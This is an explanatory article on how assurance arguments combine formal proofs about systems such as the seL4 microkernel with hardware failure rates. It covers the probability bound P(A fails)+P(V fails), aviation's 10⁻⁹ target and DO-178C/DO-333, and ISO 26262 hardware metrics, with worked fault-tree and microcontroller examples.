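# Combining formal proofs with hardware failure rates in assurance arguments

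## Why a proof about a computer still needs a hardware failure rate

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, to show that a program or a hardware design meets a precise specification. Reliability engineering studies how often physical equipment breaks. An engineer who wants to rely on a verified computer in an aircraft, a car or a power station needs both, because the proof is about a mathematical description of the computer, and the physical computer can still break. The engineer combines them in an assurance argument (many industries say "safety case" or "assurance case"), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

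A formal proof shows that a hardware assumption A implies a system property S: if the hardware behaves in a certain way, the system has that property. For a flight computer, S might be "the computer always sends the correct command to the rudder". Further proof about the software cannot show whether A is true of a particular computer on a particular day.

### What one verified system assumes

The seL4 microkernel illustrates how much A can contain. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control over the hardware, and a microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. seL4 runs in autonomous aircraft and production electric cars. The first proof shows that the kernel's 8,500 lines of C code do what its specification requires. It took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). Later proofs extend this result to the binary code that the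 processor executes, and others show that the kernel can keep the programs running on it from interfering with one another.

The developers publish what all this rests on. The hardware entries in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* come to the following:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- The caches and the translation lookaside buffer (the processor's small store of recent address translations) work as advertised, and the kernel's hand-written code manages them correctly.
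- Memory behaves in a certain standard way while the kernel itself is running. The developers proved the conditions they think this requires, but no machine check shows that their list of conditions is complete.
- Only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly. Any other device with that power, such as a network card, must be absent or must not misbehave.
- For the proof about secrecy alone, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The Foundation knows this to be false, since timing channels lie outside the model.

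Some software is on the list too: about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of code that run at start-up. The list has shrunk since the original paper, in which Klein et al. (2009) also had to assume a correct compiler. An automatic tool now removes that assumption on the architectures it supports by checking the compiler's output. Hardware has stayed on the list since 2009, and the seL4 Foundation does not expect that to change. Some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and people have to validate them by means other than proof. If a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, the proof's predictions do not apply.

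Heiser notes that the Arm and RISC-V processor families now have formal specifications of their instruction sets, and that the seL4 proofs connect to them, but that nothing guarantees a chip on sale conforms to its specification. Heiser also warns that the proofs' guarantees no longer hold if the hardware is buggy, or if someone makes it misbehave by irradiating it, overclocking it or hammering its memory.

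The same limit applies beyond seL4, including to software that checks mathematical proofs. In *Developments in Formal Proofs*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2014) notes that all physical devices are prone to failure, and that a correctness proof is about an idealised description of a thing.

### Faults and rates

A fault is a defect in hardware or software that can put a system into an incorrect state, and a failure occurs when the system no longer delivers the correct service (Butler, 2008, *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*). A fault can remain in a machine for years without causing a failure.

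Random hardware faults have physical causes and occur unpredictably. A permanent fault, such as a worn-out transistor, stays, while a transient fault passes and leaves the chip undamaged. The standard example of a transient fault is a particle strike, in which an alpha particle from the chip's packaging, or a neutron that a cosmic ray has knocked loose in the atmosphere, deposits enough charge to flip a stored bit. The wrong bit remains until something overwrites it. Hales notes that the rate of these errors depends on the hardware's architecture and the altitude at which the computer is running. *Formal Design and Verification of a Reliable Computing Platform for Real-Time Control* (Butler, Di Vito and Holloway, 1994) takes transient faults to be typically ten times as frequent as permanent ones.

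Designers have two main defences. Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each word of data, so the memory controller can repair one flipped bit and, in the usual scheme, detect two. In majority voting, several computers run the same program on the same inputs, and the system acts on the answer most of them give.

Voting does little against a systematic fault, which is a mistake in specification, design or manufacture that causes failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. Three identical processors with the same design bug will all give the same wrong answer. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several redundant parts fail from one shared cause. Butler's list of such causes includes logical errors in a processor's design, software bugs and lightning.

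The basic measure of random faults is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. If the rate λ is constant, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The mean time between failures is 1/λ. Chip makers use a smaller unit, the FIT, which is one failure per billion device-hours. When a machine needs all its parts to work, their failure rates add, so a computer with a thousand components at 100 FIT each has a rate of 100,000 FIT, or 10⁻⁴ per hour.

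Failures per hour is a poor measure for equipment that rarely has to act, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it is needed.

Systematic faults, such as software bugs, have probabilities like random ones, as John Rushby explains in *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009). Software does not wear out, and a software fault is certain to cause a failure once circumstances activate it. But those circumstances occur with some probability. Almost any input will trigger some bugs, while others need a rare combination of circumstances. So a failure rate for software makes sense, but it depends on the inputs the program receives as well as on the program.

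### The schema and the bound

Butler, Di Vito and Holloway worked on NASA's Reliable Computing Platform, a design in which several voting processors look to the application programmer like a single very dependable one. In their report, formal methods prove statements of the form "A implies S", and reliability analysis calculates the probability of A. Butler's later primer replaces A with "Enough Good Hardware". The name fits because A requires only enough of the voting processors to be working, not all of them.

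The report makes one further assumption openly. Its authors take it that verification makes failure from design faults negligible, so their reliability model has no entry for design errors at all. That is a convenient simplification, and a general argument should not start with it. Let V be the statement that the proof shows what it claims, meaning that for the system as built, A really does guarantee S. If A and V are both true, S is true. So whenever S fails, at least one of A and V has failed, and:

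P(S fails) ≤ P(A fails or V fails)

= P(A fails) + P(V fails) − P(both fail)

≤ P(A fails) + P(V fails)

The last step only drops a non-negative quantity, so the bound needs no assumption of independence. Suppose P(A fails) is 10⁻³ and P(V fails) is 10⁻⁴. If the two failures never coincide, the probability of at least one is 1.1 × 10⁻³. If V fails only when A does, it is 10⁻³. Every other degree of correlation gives a value in between, so the sum is an upper bound in every case. Independence would be needed only to multiply the two probabilities.

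In any valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this theorem to Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams. A companion theorem shows that when the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities reaches the bound, so nobody can tighten it without knowing more about the case. Long arguments have a disadvantage, since each extra premise adds its own uncertainty to the sum.

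Rushby ranks the ways V could be false, based on experience. The largest worry is that someone has formalised the requirements, the design or the assumptions incorrectly, so that the theorem is true but doesn't mean what its readers think. Next is incompleteness, where the analysis misses some part of the system. A bug in the proof-checking software is a distant third.

seL4 illustrates the worry about incompleteness. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes account of address translation for devices, of debugging interfaces or of kernel start-up. For release 17.0.0, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced in 2026, the developers fixed issues in unverified configurations and audited the code in verified ones that the proofs do not reach. The release contained security-relevant changes, and the AI company Anthropic had reported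 a number of the issues. Nothing here contradicts the proofs. An assessor who took "seL4 is verified" to cover the whole kernel on any board, however, would have been wrong about V.

The border between A and V is partly a matter of convention. If the formal model misdescribes how a healthy processor treats its cache, one assessor may say that the hardware does not behave as assumed, and another that the proof rests on a bad formalisation. Either classification is acceptable as long as at least one of the two terms includes the hazard.

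### Chance and ignorance

The two terms in the bound describe different kinds of uncertainty. Rushby distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the world. The next toss of a fair coin is an example of aleatory uncertainty, because studying the coin does not help anyone predict the result. Uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic, because many tosses can reduce it.

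A hardware failure rate involves both chance and incomplete knowledge. The time of the next failure is random even when the rate is known, and engineers know the rate only approximately, though more device-hours of data will narrow the estimate. The probability that V fails involves no such chance, at least for one particular proof, because the theorem either means what its readers think or does not. That probability expresses an assessor's degree of belief.

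A single claim can carry both kinds of uncertainty. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building assurance cases, gives the example of 95% confidence that a system's reliability is better than 99.9%. The 99.9% describes the system, and the 95% describes how sure the assessor is of that claim. People dispute whether confidence figures like the 95% can be taken at face value. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can yet obtain a reliable absolute probability for confidence in a whole safety case, and adopts the *Assurance 2.0* method mainly for the comparisons it allows. Adding such a figure to a measured failure rate is mathematically valid, but the total is then also a degree of belief, and it is no more reliable than the less reliable of the two.

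### A ten-hour flight

Suppose a single flight computer's hardware fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours on average. This figure is pessimistic but not absurd. An Apollo-era design document on the website of the NASA Office of Logic Design gives a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours for a medium-sized computer built from high-reliability parts, 500 hours for one built from commercial parts, and about 13,000 hours for the Apollo guidance computers in the field. Modern processors fail less often, and Butler's worked examples use 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. But if 10⁻⁵ covers only permanent faults and transient faults are ten times as frequent, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, on the worst-case assumption that every transient fault disables the processor.

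Over a ten-hour flight, the probability that the hardware fails is 1 − e^(−0.001), or about 10⁻³. Suppose the rudder stops getting correct commands when the hardware fails, so that S fails whenever A does. The probability that S fails is then at least about 10⁻³, and by the bound it is at most about 10⁻³ plus any remaining doubt about the proof. A flawless proof of the software would remove that doubt, but the probability that S fails would still be about 10⁻³.

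Aviation's target for a failure that could destroy the aircraft is near 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or 10⁻⁸ over ten hours. The computer's probability of failure is 100,000 times higher than that. At Butler's lowest rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, it would still be 3,000 times higher than the target.

Several voting computers can close a gap of that size, at least on paper, but the bound then depends mainly on doubt about the proof. If redundancy reduced the hardware term to 10⁻⁹ for the flight while an assessor still saw a 10⁻⁴ probability that the proof did not show what it was supposed to, the bound would be about 10⁻⁴, and better hardware would barely lower it.

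### Three ways for the hardware assumption to fail

The hardware term splits in the same way as the whole. Random faults, processor design bugs and tampering can each defeat A, so P(A fails) is at most the sum of their probabilities, whatever the correlations among them. We can calculate this sum only if we have a value for each probability.

Random faults come from physical processes that occur at much the same rate in every chip of a given type under the same conditions. A manufacturer can therefore run thousands of chips, count the failures and use the result to estimate the failure rate of new chips of that type. Altitude, temperature and age change the rate, and engineers can measure those effects too.

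A design bug has a failure rate only relative to a workload, because one program may trigger it every hour and another never. A software change can therefore alter a chip's failure rate overnight. Tampering depends on an attacker's decision. Someone who has learned to flip bits with Rowhammer, which rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row of memory to disturb neighbouring rows, chooses which machine to attack and when, so ten years without an attack provide little evidence about the risk in the week after the technique becomes public.

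## How aviation sets a number for hardware and none for software

Aircraft engineers calculate a probability for random hardware faults and compare it with a published target. They handle mistakes in software and chip design through a separate process that produces no probability.

### Where 10⁻⁹ comes from

Rushby explains aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour with a fleet calculation. Take an aircraft type with 100 members, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

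100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

Suppose engineers find ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems. For none of these 100 failures to be expected in the life of the fleet, their combined rate can be at most about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Dividing that equally gives each failure a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The word "expect" is fairly loose here. At exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, one particular failure has a 1% chance of occurring somewhere in the fleet's 10⁷ hours, so a regulator can reasonably say that it does not anticipate that failure. But the expected number of catastrophes from all 100 is one, and if they occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. A larger fleet raises all of these figures. In lectures a year later, *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) assumed 1,000 aircraft and 10⁸ hours but still arrived at 10⁻⁹, because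 he counted only ten dangerous systems.

An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the history of the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition. In the 1960s the British authorities certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and roughly estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking the sum over every hazard proved onerous, so the authorities assumed, without counting, that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

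The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values since. It says they are not accident-rate goals, and it keeps them because aircraft certified with them, along with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, have had an acceptable safety record. That record supports the combination of all three, so it would be hard to use it as evidence for 10⁻⁹ rather than, say, 10⁻⁸. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also plans to apply the 10⁻⁹ figure to some electric air taxis that will carry passengers over crowded areas.

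### The current rule

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards for large aircraft sets the legal requirement. Its current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on 26 September 2024. A catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure", while less severe conditions may be more frequent. The rule gives these frequencies in words, and the advisory guidance gives the figures.

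The table below shows the scale alongside the level of rigour that DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, assigns to each severity. The last column gives the number of objectives that developers must meet at that level, as reported in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014).

| Failure condition | Effect | Required likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
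|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |

A condition is "extremely improbable" if it is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. The European rule, CS 25.1309, is nearly the same. EASA revised it in January 2020, and the FAA then aligned its own text as far as it could, so most of the remaining differences are in wording. The European upper limit for a catastrophic condition is also 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, as the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024) notes.

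The FAA treats the figures as aids to judgement. A calculated result up to three times the catastrophic limit can still pass as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, since data on component failures are rarely precise. But a calculation that meets 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. A group of failures counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so a manufacturer cannot satisfy the rule just by installing a duplicate.

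### A small fault tree

Two documents from the standards body SAE International describe how manufacturers usually show compliance. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A covers the methods of safety assessment. Engineers first list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed, which gives them the failure conditions and their severities. For each serious failure condition they draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the condition and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the events that could cause it.

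In a small fault tree example, an aircraft moves its rudder through two identical computers, either of which can do the job alone. Each computer's hardware fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a failed computer detects its own fault and disconnects itself. The main electrical supply fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a switch should then connect a backup. The switch also breaks at 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nobody notices until mechanics test it, which they do every 100 hours. An average flight lasts 2.5 hours. The top of the tree is the condition "the rudder stops getting correct commands", which an OR gate connects to four branches.

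| Branch | Calculation for one flight | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware of both computers fails | (10⁻⁵ × 2.5)² = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Main power fails while the switch is already broken | (10⁻⁶ × 2.5) × (10⁻⁶ × 100) = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Error in the program that both computers run | Level A | No number |
| Error in the design of a chip that both computers contain | Level A | No number |

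The two branches with numbers add up to 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about a third of what the target allows.

The broken switch is a latent failure, meaning one that nobody detects when it happens, and the 2024 rule added a test for such failures. If a catastrophe needs only two failures and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, the hidden one must have a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, and the remaining risk once it has happened must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The switch meets both limits, with a probability of 10⁻⁴ and a remaining risk of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The manufacturer must also show that adding protection is impractical. The FAA acknowledges that, before this change, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one more could cause a catastrophic accident.

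The first branch multiplies two probabilities, which is valid only if the computers fail independently. Engineers therefore look for anything that could disable both at once, such as a fire, a fluid leak or a shared power line. The FAA also counts mistakes in requirements, design and manufacture among these possible causes.

The hardware rates are estimates too. The FAA asks for a component's constant failure rate, after early failures and before wear-out, taken from service history where there is any. It requires manufacturers to justify their data and to add a safety margin where they cannot validate data that matter to the result. Even if both computers' failure rates were twice the estimates, the total would rise only from 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, which the regulator could still accept.

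Suppose the program has a bug that circumstances trigger once in 10⁷ hours. The rudder would then stop receiving correct commands at a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times the target and nearly 300 times the calculated total. The calculated total would still be 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, because leaving the software branch blank has the same effect on the sum as entering zero. Butler and his colleagues made this simplification openly for NASA's voting computers.

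Software gets no number because of how the FAA guidance defines its terms. The 10⁻⁹ target applies to failure conditions, which result from "failures or errors", so it covers design mistakes. But errors "are not considered to be failures", and the prescribed calculation uses component failure rates and the probabilities of outside conditions such as strong crosswinds. The target therefore covers more than the calculated probability that engineers compare with it.

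Aviation also leaves some risks other than software without a number. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots and mechanics, and its definition of external events excludes sabotage. For crew actions, engineers check that the crew can recognise the warning and manage the workload, then assume that the crew will respond correctly.

The branches with numbers depend on those without them. The first branch assumes that a computer with broken hardware always disconnects itself, and software usually makes that decision. Rushby said in a 2010 talk that most failures in flight software come from faults in the fault tolerance, which is meant to cope with broken hardware. In the 2008 accident on Qantas Flight 72, for example, the flight computers acted on bad data from a single faulty unit.

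### What replaces the number

Testing before release can generally demonstrate software failure rates only down to about 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ per hour, far short of the target. So regulators accept development assurance, which the FAA defines as planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous the work must be. Engineers give each function, and then each piece of software or complex electronics, a development assurance level from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). Many people still use the older name, design assurance level.

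A system's architecture can change the assurance levels its parts need. Rushby cites the original ARP4754, under which a complex Level C channel could serve in a Level A system if a much simpler Level A monitor watched it. Some manufacturers also fit dissimilar computers, so that a bug in one program is less likely to affect them all. Neither measure provides a software failure probability for the fault tree unless someone knows how often the different programs fail together.

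DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, governs the software. Developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level ones, and write code from those. They must trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement. They review each stage, and for many Level A objectives someone other than the author must do the checking. They derive tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code's structure.

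At Level A the measure of test thoroughness is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose a program should deploy the thrust reversers if the aircraft is on the ground *and* the pilot has selected reverse. Level B requires tests in which this decision comes out both true and false. Two tests are enough, one with both conditions true and one with both false. If the programmer typed "or" in place of "and", the program would still pass both. MC/DC also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, so it adds a test on the ground with reverse not selected and one in the air with reverse selected. The faulty program deploys the reversers in both, which exposes the bug.

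MC/DC measures coverage of the code that exists, so it doesn't detect a condition that is missing from the program. If the requirements should also have mentioned wheel speed but don't, the tests can reach full coverage without revealing the omission. Every method that starts from the written requirements, including proof, has this limitation. Rushby considers wrong requirements the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems.

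The corresponding standard for custom and programmable chips, DO-254, uses the same levels and a similar process of requirements, traceability and verification. Level A and B designs need extra evidence, and formal methods are one of the options for providing it. Off-the-shelf processors are harder to assure because aircraft manufacturers seldom see the design records and have to rely more on service experience and the chip maker's published errata. A chip can appear twice in a fault tree, once with a failure rate for physical breakdown and once with an assurance level for design mistakes.

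### Proof in place of tests

RTCA issued DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, along with DO-178C. DO-333 allows developers to meet some objectives by proof instead of review or testing, including showing that the code satisfies its low-level requirements. They must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when the property could be false, and they must justify every assumption the analysis makes.

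Measures such as MC/DC apply only to tests, so DO-333 provides substitutes where proofs replace tests. Developers show that the proof covers each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, and that every part of the code corresponds to a requirement. If they did the proof on source code, they also have to show that the property still holds after compilation. They must still run some tests on the real computer, because these can reveal a mistake in the proof's model of the machine.

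Before the supplement existed, Airbus had already replaced the usual unit tests with proofs for part of the most critical software on the A380. Its engineers wrote down what each small unit of C code should do and proved that it did so with a tool named Caveat. A second tool, Astrée, analyses a whole program and shows that it is free of certain run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. Researchers in Paris used it in 2003 on the primary flight-control software of the A340. A third, aiT, calculates an upper limit on how long a program can take to run. It needs a detailed model of the processor's cache and pipeline (the stages each instruction passes through), so its result depends on the same kind of hardware assumption as seL4's proofs.

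These proofs can be stronger evidence than tests, because a proof covers every input that the model allows. But software that was proved correct and software that was only tested both appear in the fault tree as Level A, with no number beside them.

### From objectives to failure rates

In 2009, Rushby questioned how the software levels in DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, could relate to failure rates. DO-178B had 57 objectives at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A, and under the safety rules these levels correspond to failure rates of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. He asked why the eight extra objectives at Level B should make software a hundred times less likely to fail, and why the single addition at Level A, MC/DC testing, should make it a hundred times less likely again. The last step puzzled him most, because a coverage test is quite unlike the random testing that can measure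 a failure rate. DO-178C changed the counts, but the problem remains. Level A now has two more objectives than Level B, because developers must also check any machine code they cannot trace to the source.

Under DO-178B, developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", and safety assessors may not use the level as they would use a hardware rate (quoted in Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010, *Software safety*). This removes any contradiction within the software standard, but it leaves the aircraft-level claim without support. The manufacturer still has to argue that loss of correct commands to the rudder is extremely improbable, and the program can cause that loss.

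Habli and colleagues describe a large "inductive gap" between the failure rate that a safety function needs and the evidence that its developers followed a good process, because good tools and methods do not necessarily produce software with that rate. They quote the safety engineer John McDermid, who judged in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that the processes for higher levels yield lower failure rates, though he granted that his assessment was not conclusive. Their remedy is for developers to write an explicit argument about the product itself, stating which evidence supports which safety function and why that evidence is strong enough. A proof that a particular function always behaves as specified fits such an argument much better than a certificate that the team met 71 objectives. The remedy makes the gap easier to see and debate, but it still gives no failure rate.

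The best defence of current practice gives up the idea that more objectives mean a lower rate. Rushby and colleagues suggest that more objectives mean more confidence in one fixed claim, that the software contains no faults able to cause a failure of the severity in question. Let p be the probability that this claim is true, and let q be the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

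p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as flights accumulate, while the first stays constant. If a certifier can justify p = 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that the software never fails, however large the fleet becomes. The chance that it ever fails is then at most 1%, which is what the 10⁻⁹ target allows for one failure condition over 10⁷ hours. On this account, the failure of a Level A program can justifiably be called "extremely improbable" without anyone measuring a failure rate.

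Certifiers also want protection in case the software is faulty, and the service record can provide some of it. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, whereas a successful aircraft type could make 10⁸ or 10⁹ in its life. So Rushby and colleagues propose that initial certification needs to justify only, say, the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they are evidence for the next six with a larger fleet, and so on. Rushby and colleagues present this as an explanation of how certification already works and as a hypothesis to test. They do not report measured values of p, but they propose experiments, including asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail.

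The flight record is not enough to support the argument on its own. The same paper notes that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights. Even if software had never caused a catastrophe on any of them, the usual statistical bound would give 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. For flights of one or two hours, that is still tens of times above 10⁻⁹ per hour. The rest of the support has to come from p, and so from a judgement about the quality of the development work. The record also covers only the software that flew, so when a manufacturer installs a new version, someone has to argue that the old flights still count as evidence for it.

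## How cars and industrial plants budget hardware failures

Car makers also calculate a probability for random hardware faults and use a prescribed process to deal with design mistakes. Unlike aviation's rules, theirs include a score for how well a computer's built-in checks catch its faults.

The rules for cars are in ISO 26262, a standard for electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles, first published in 2011. Van Eikema Hommes (2012), in a US government presentation, describes it as an adaptation of IEC 61508, an older, more general standard that industrial plants use. Engineers first write safety goals, such as "the steering must not turn the wheels without a command". They then rate the hazard behind each goal by how badly it could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive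 Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest.

### Three measures

A single-point fault directly violates a safety goal, with no check to stop it. Most designs therefore include safety mechanisms, which detect a fault and put the system into a safe state. Diagnostic coverage is the percentage of an element's dangerous faults that a mechanism catches in time. The dangerous faults it misses are residual faults. The mechanism can also have a latent fault, like the broken backup switch in the aircraft example.

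If λ is the failure rate of all the safety-related hardware, the first two measures are percentages of it:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ of single-point and residual faults) / λ

latent fault metric = 1 − (λ of latent faults) / (λ − λ of single-point and residual faults)

The third, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), is the average probability per hour, over the system's operating life, that random faults violate the safety goal. ISO (2018) gives these targets, which at ASIL B are only recommendations:

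| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | PMHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 100 FIT |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 100 FIT |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10 FIT |

### One microcontroller

Suppose a power-steering system contains a microcontroller, a single chip with a processor, memory and input/output circuits. The figures below are invented but plausible.

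| Part of the chip | Raw rate (FIT) | Diagnostic coverage | Residual rate (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory with error correction | 200 | 99.5% | 1.0 |
| Processor with a second core that repeats its work | 60 | 99% | 0.6 |
| Input/output circuits with plausibility checks | 40 | 96.5% | 1.4 |
| Whole chip | 300 | 99% | 3.0 |

The single-point fault metric is 1 − 3/300, or 99%. If latent faults in the checking circuits account for 15 of the other 297 FIT, the latent fault metric is 1 − 15/297, or about 95%.

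The PMHF also has to include double faults, in which a check breaks first and the part it monitored breaks later. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) takes 9,500 operating hours as a typical life for a car. Over that time, the probability that a latent fault has already disabled a check averages about 7 × 10⁻⁵. Even if one such fault disabled every check on the chip, double faults would add only 0.02 FIT. The total of about 3 FIT therefore comes almost entirely from residual faults.

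The 10 FIT target applies to the whole steering system, so the other parts must share the remaining 7 FIT. The steering example in *In Compliance* includes a chip that drives the motor, with a raw rate of 28 FIT and a check that covers 90% of its faults, which leaves 2.8 FIT. Together the two chips use 5.8 FIT, which is within the target, but their combined single-point fault metric is only 98.2%, which is too low. A chip with a raw rate of 2,000 FIT and 99% coverage would pass that metric's test but leave 20 FIT, which exceeds the target.

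Real parts can have the same mismatch. Texas Instruments' *Summary of ISO 26262 Safety Metrics at Device Level* (2021) gives one of the company's automotive transceivers a PMHF of 3.67 FIT but a single-point fault metric of 80.75%. A car maker using the part for an ASIL D goal would probably have to add its own checks.

The result is sensitive to diagnostic coverage. If the microcontroller's coverage were 98% instead of 99%, its residual rate would double, just as if its raw failure rate had doubled. But the inputs can be rough estimates. In Compliance's 90% figure for the motor driver comes from an annex to ISO 26262. The chip maker Freescale describes dividing a chip's raw failure rate among its functions by area, then splitting each function's share equally among the ways it can fail. Engineers can replace assumed coverage with measurements from deliberately injected faults or with formal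 fault analysis of the chip.

ISO lets manufacturers evaluate each hardware part separately instead of meeting the PMHF target. By default, this method limits each part's residual failure rate to about 0.1 FIT at ASIL D. If the whole microcontroller counted as one part, its 3 FIT would be 30 times that, though the standard lets engineers justify a different limit.

### Where the failure rates come from

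ISO accepts three sources for the raw rates: recognised handbooks, statistics on parts that customers return, and expert judgement against criteria set in advance.

Rajaram's *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates* compares the two handbooks chip makers commonly use. With Siemens's SN 29500, an engineer looks up a reference failure rate for the type of chip and its number of transistors, then multiplies it by factors for temperature, voltage and other stresses. IEC TR 62380 adds together separate rates for the silicon, the package around it and electrical overstress. Its publisher withdrew it, but the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 includes its model. Rajaram considers SN 29500 optimistic because it leaves out failures of the solder joints between chip and circuit board.

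For one automotive chip, however, Texas Instruments (2022) lists 16 FIT under IEC TR 62380 and a reference value of 30 FIT under SN 29500. Engineers still have to adjust the 30 FIT for the chip's operating conditions, so the actual difference could be more or less than a factor of two. Even so, the example shows that engineers cannot assume one handbook always gives the lower figure.

Failure rates can also be estimated from field returns, but new chips have none, and Rajaram notes that many manufacturers never receive all their failed parts. Each missed failure makes the chip look more reliable than it is. ISO asks for at least 70% confidence in a rate from field data. Showing at that confidence that a rate is below 10 FIT takes about 1.2 × 10⁸ operating hours with no failures. At 500 hours a year, roughly the IEC TR 62380 assumption for a motor controller, that is a year's driving by 240,000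 cars. A large manufacturer could collect that much data, but only after the cars are on the road.

For transient faults, engineers can put a chip in a neutron beam, count the flipped bits and scale the result to natural radiation. If 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre flip 100 bits, each neutron per square centimetre flips 10⁻⁸ bits on average. At sea level in New York, about 13 high-energy neutrons cross each square centimetre every hour, so the chip would have about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ flips per hour, or 130 FIT. *Enabling Cross-Layer Reliability and Functional Safety Assessment Through ML-Based Compact Models* (2021) notes that the flip rate varies with voltage, temperature and the physical layout of the memory, and argues that suppliers should provide a model with these parameters instead of a single number. ISO lets manufacturers address transient faults with a qualitative argument, so a car's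 calculated single-point fault metric may not include them.

### What 10 FIT means

ISO's notes describe handbook failure rates as conservative and the PMHF targets as consistent with them, so a manufacturer that uses field data may need a stricter target. The targets "do not have an absolute significance" and serve to compare a new design with existing ones. The stated aim is a residual risk comparable to that of systems "already in use and known to be safe". If up to ten systems in a car could each violate the same safety goal, each may have the full 10 FIT, so the total could reach 100 FIT.

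The 10 FIT target also permits more failures than aviation's does. A million cars with a life of 9,500 hours each would accumulate 9.5 × 10⁹ hours. At exactly 10 FIT, random hardware faults would violate the safety goal about 95 times in that period. Many of those violations would not hurt anyone, because the road might be empty or the driver might recover, but a regulator could not call such violations "not expected" in the life of the fleet.

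A PMHF is therefore useful as a rough estimate of P(A fails) in the bound P(A fails) + P(V fails), but a figure of 3 FIT is not a measured frequency.

### Design mistakes

All three measures exclude systematic faults, including bugs in the silicon, and In Compliance warns that analysts may therefore overlook these faults. Anyone investigating a car that accelerates by itself, as in the Toyota inquiries, has to consider both systematic and random faults.

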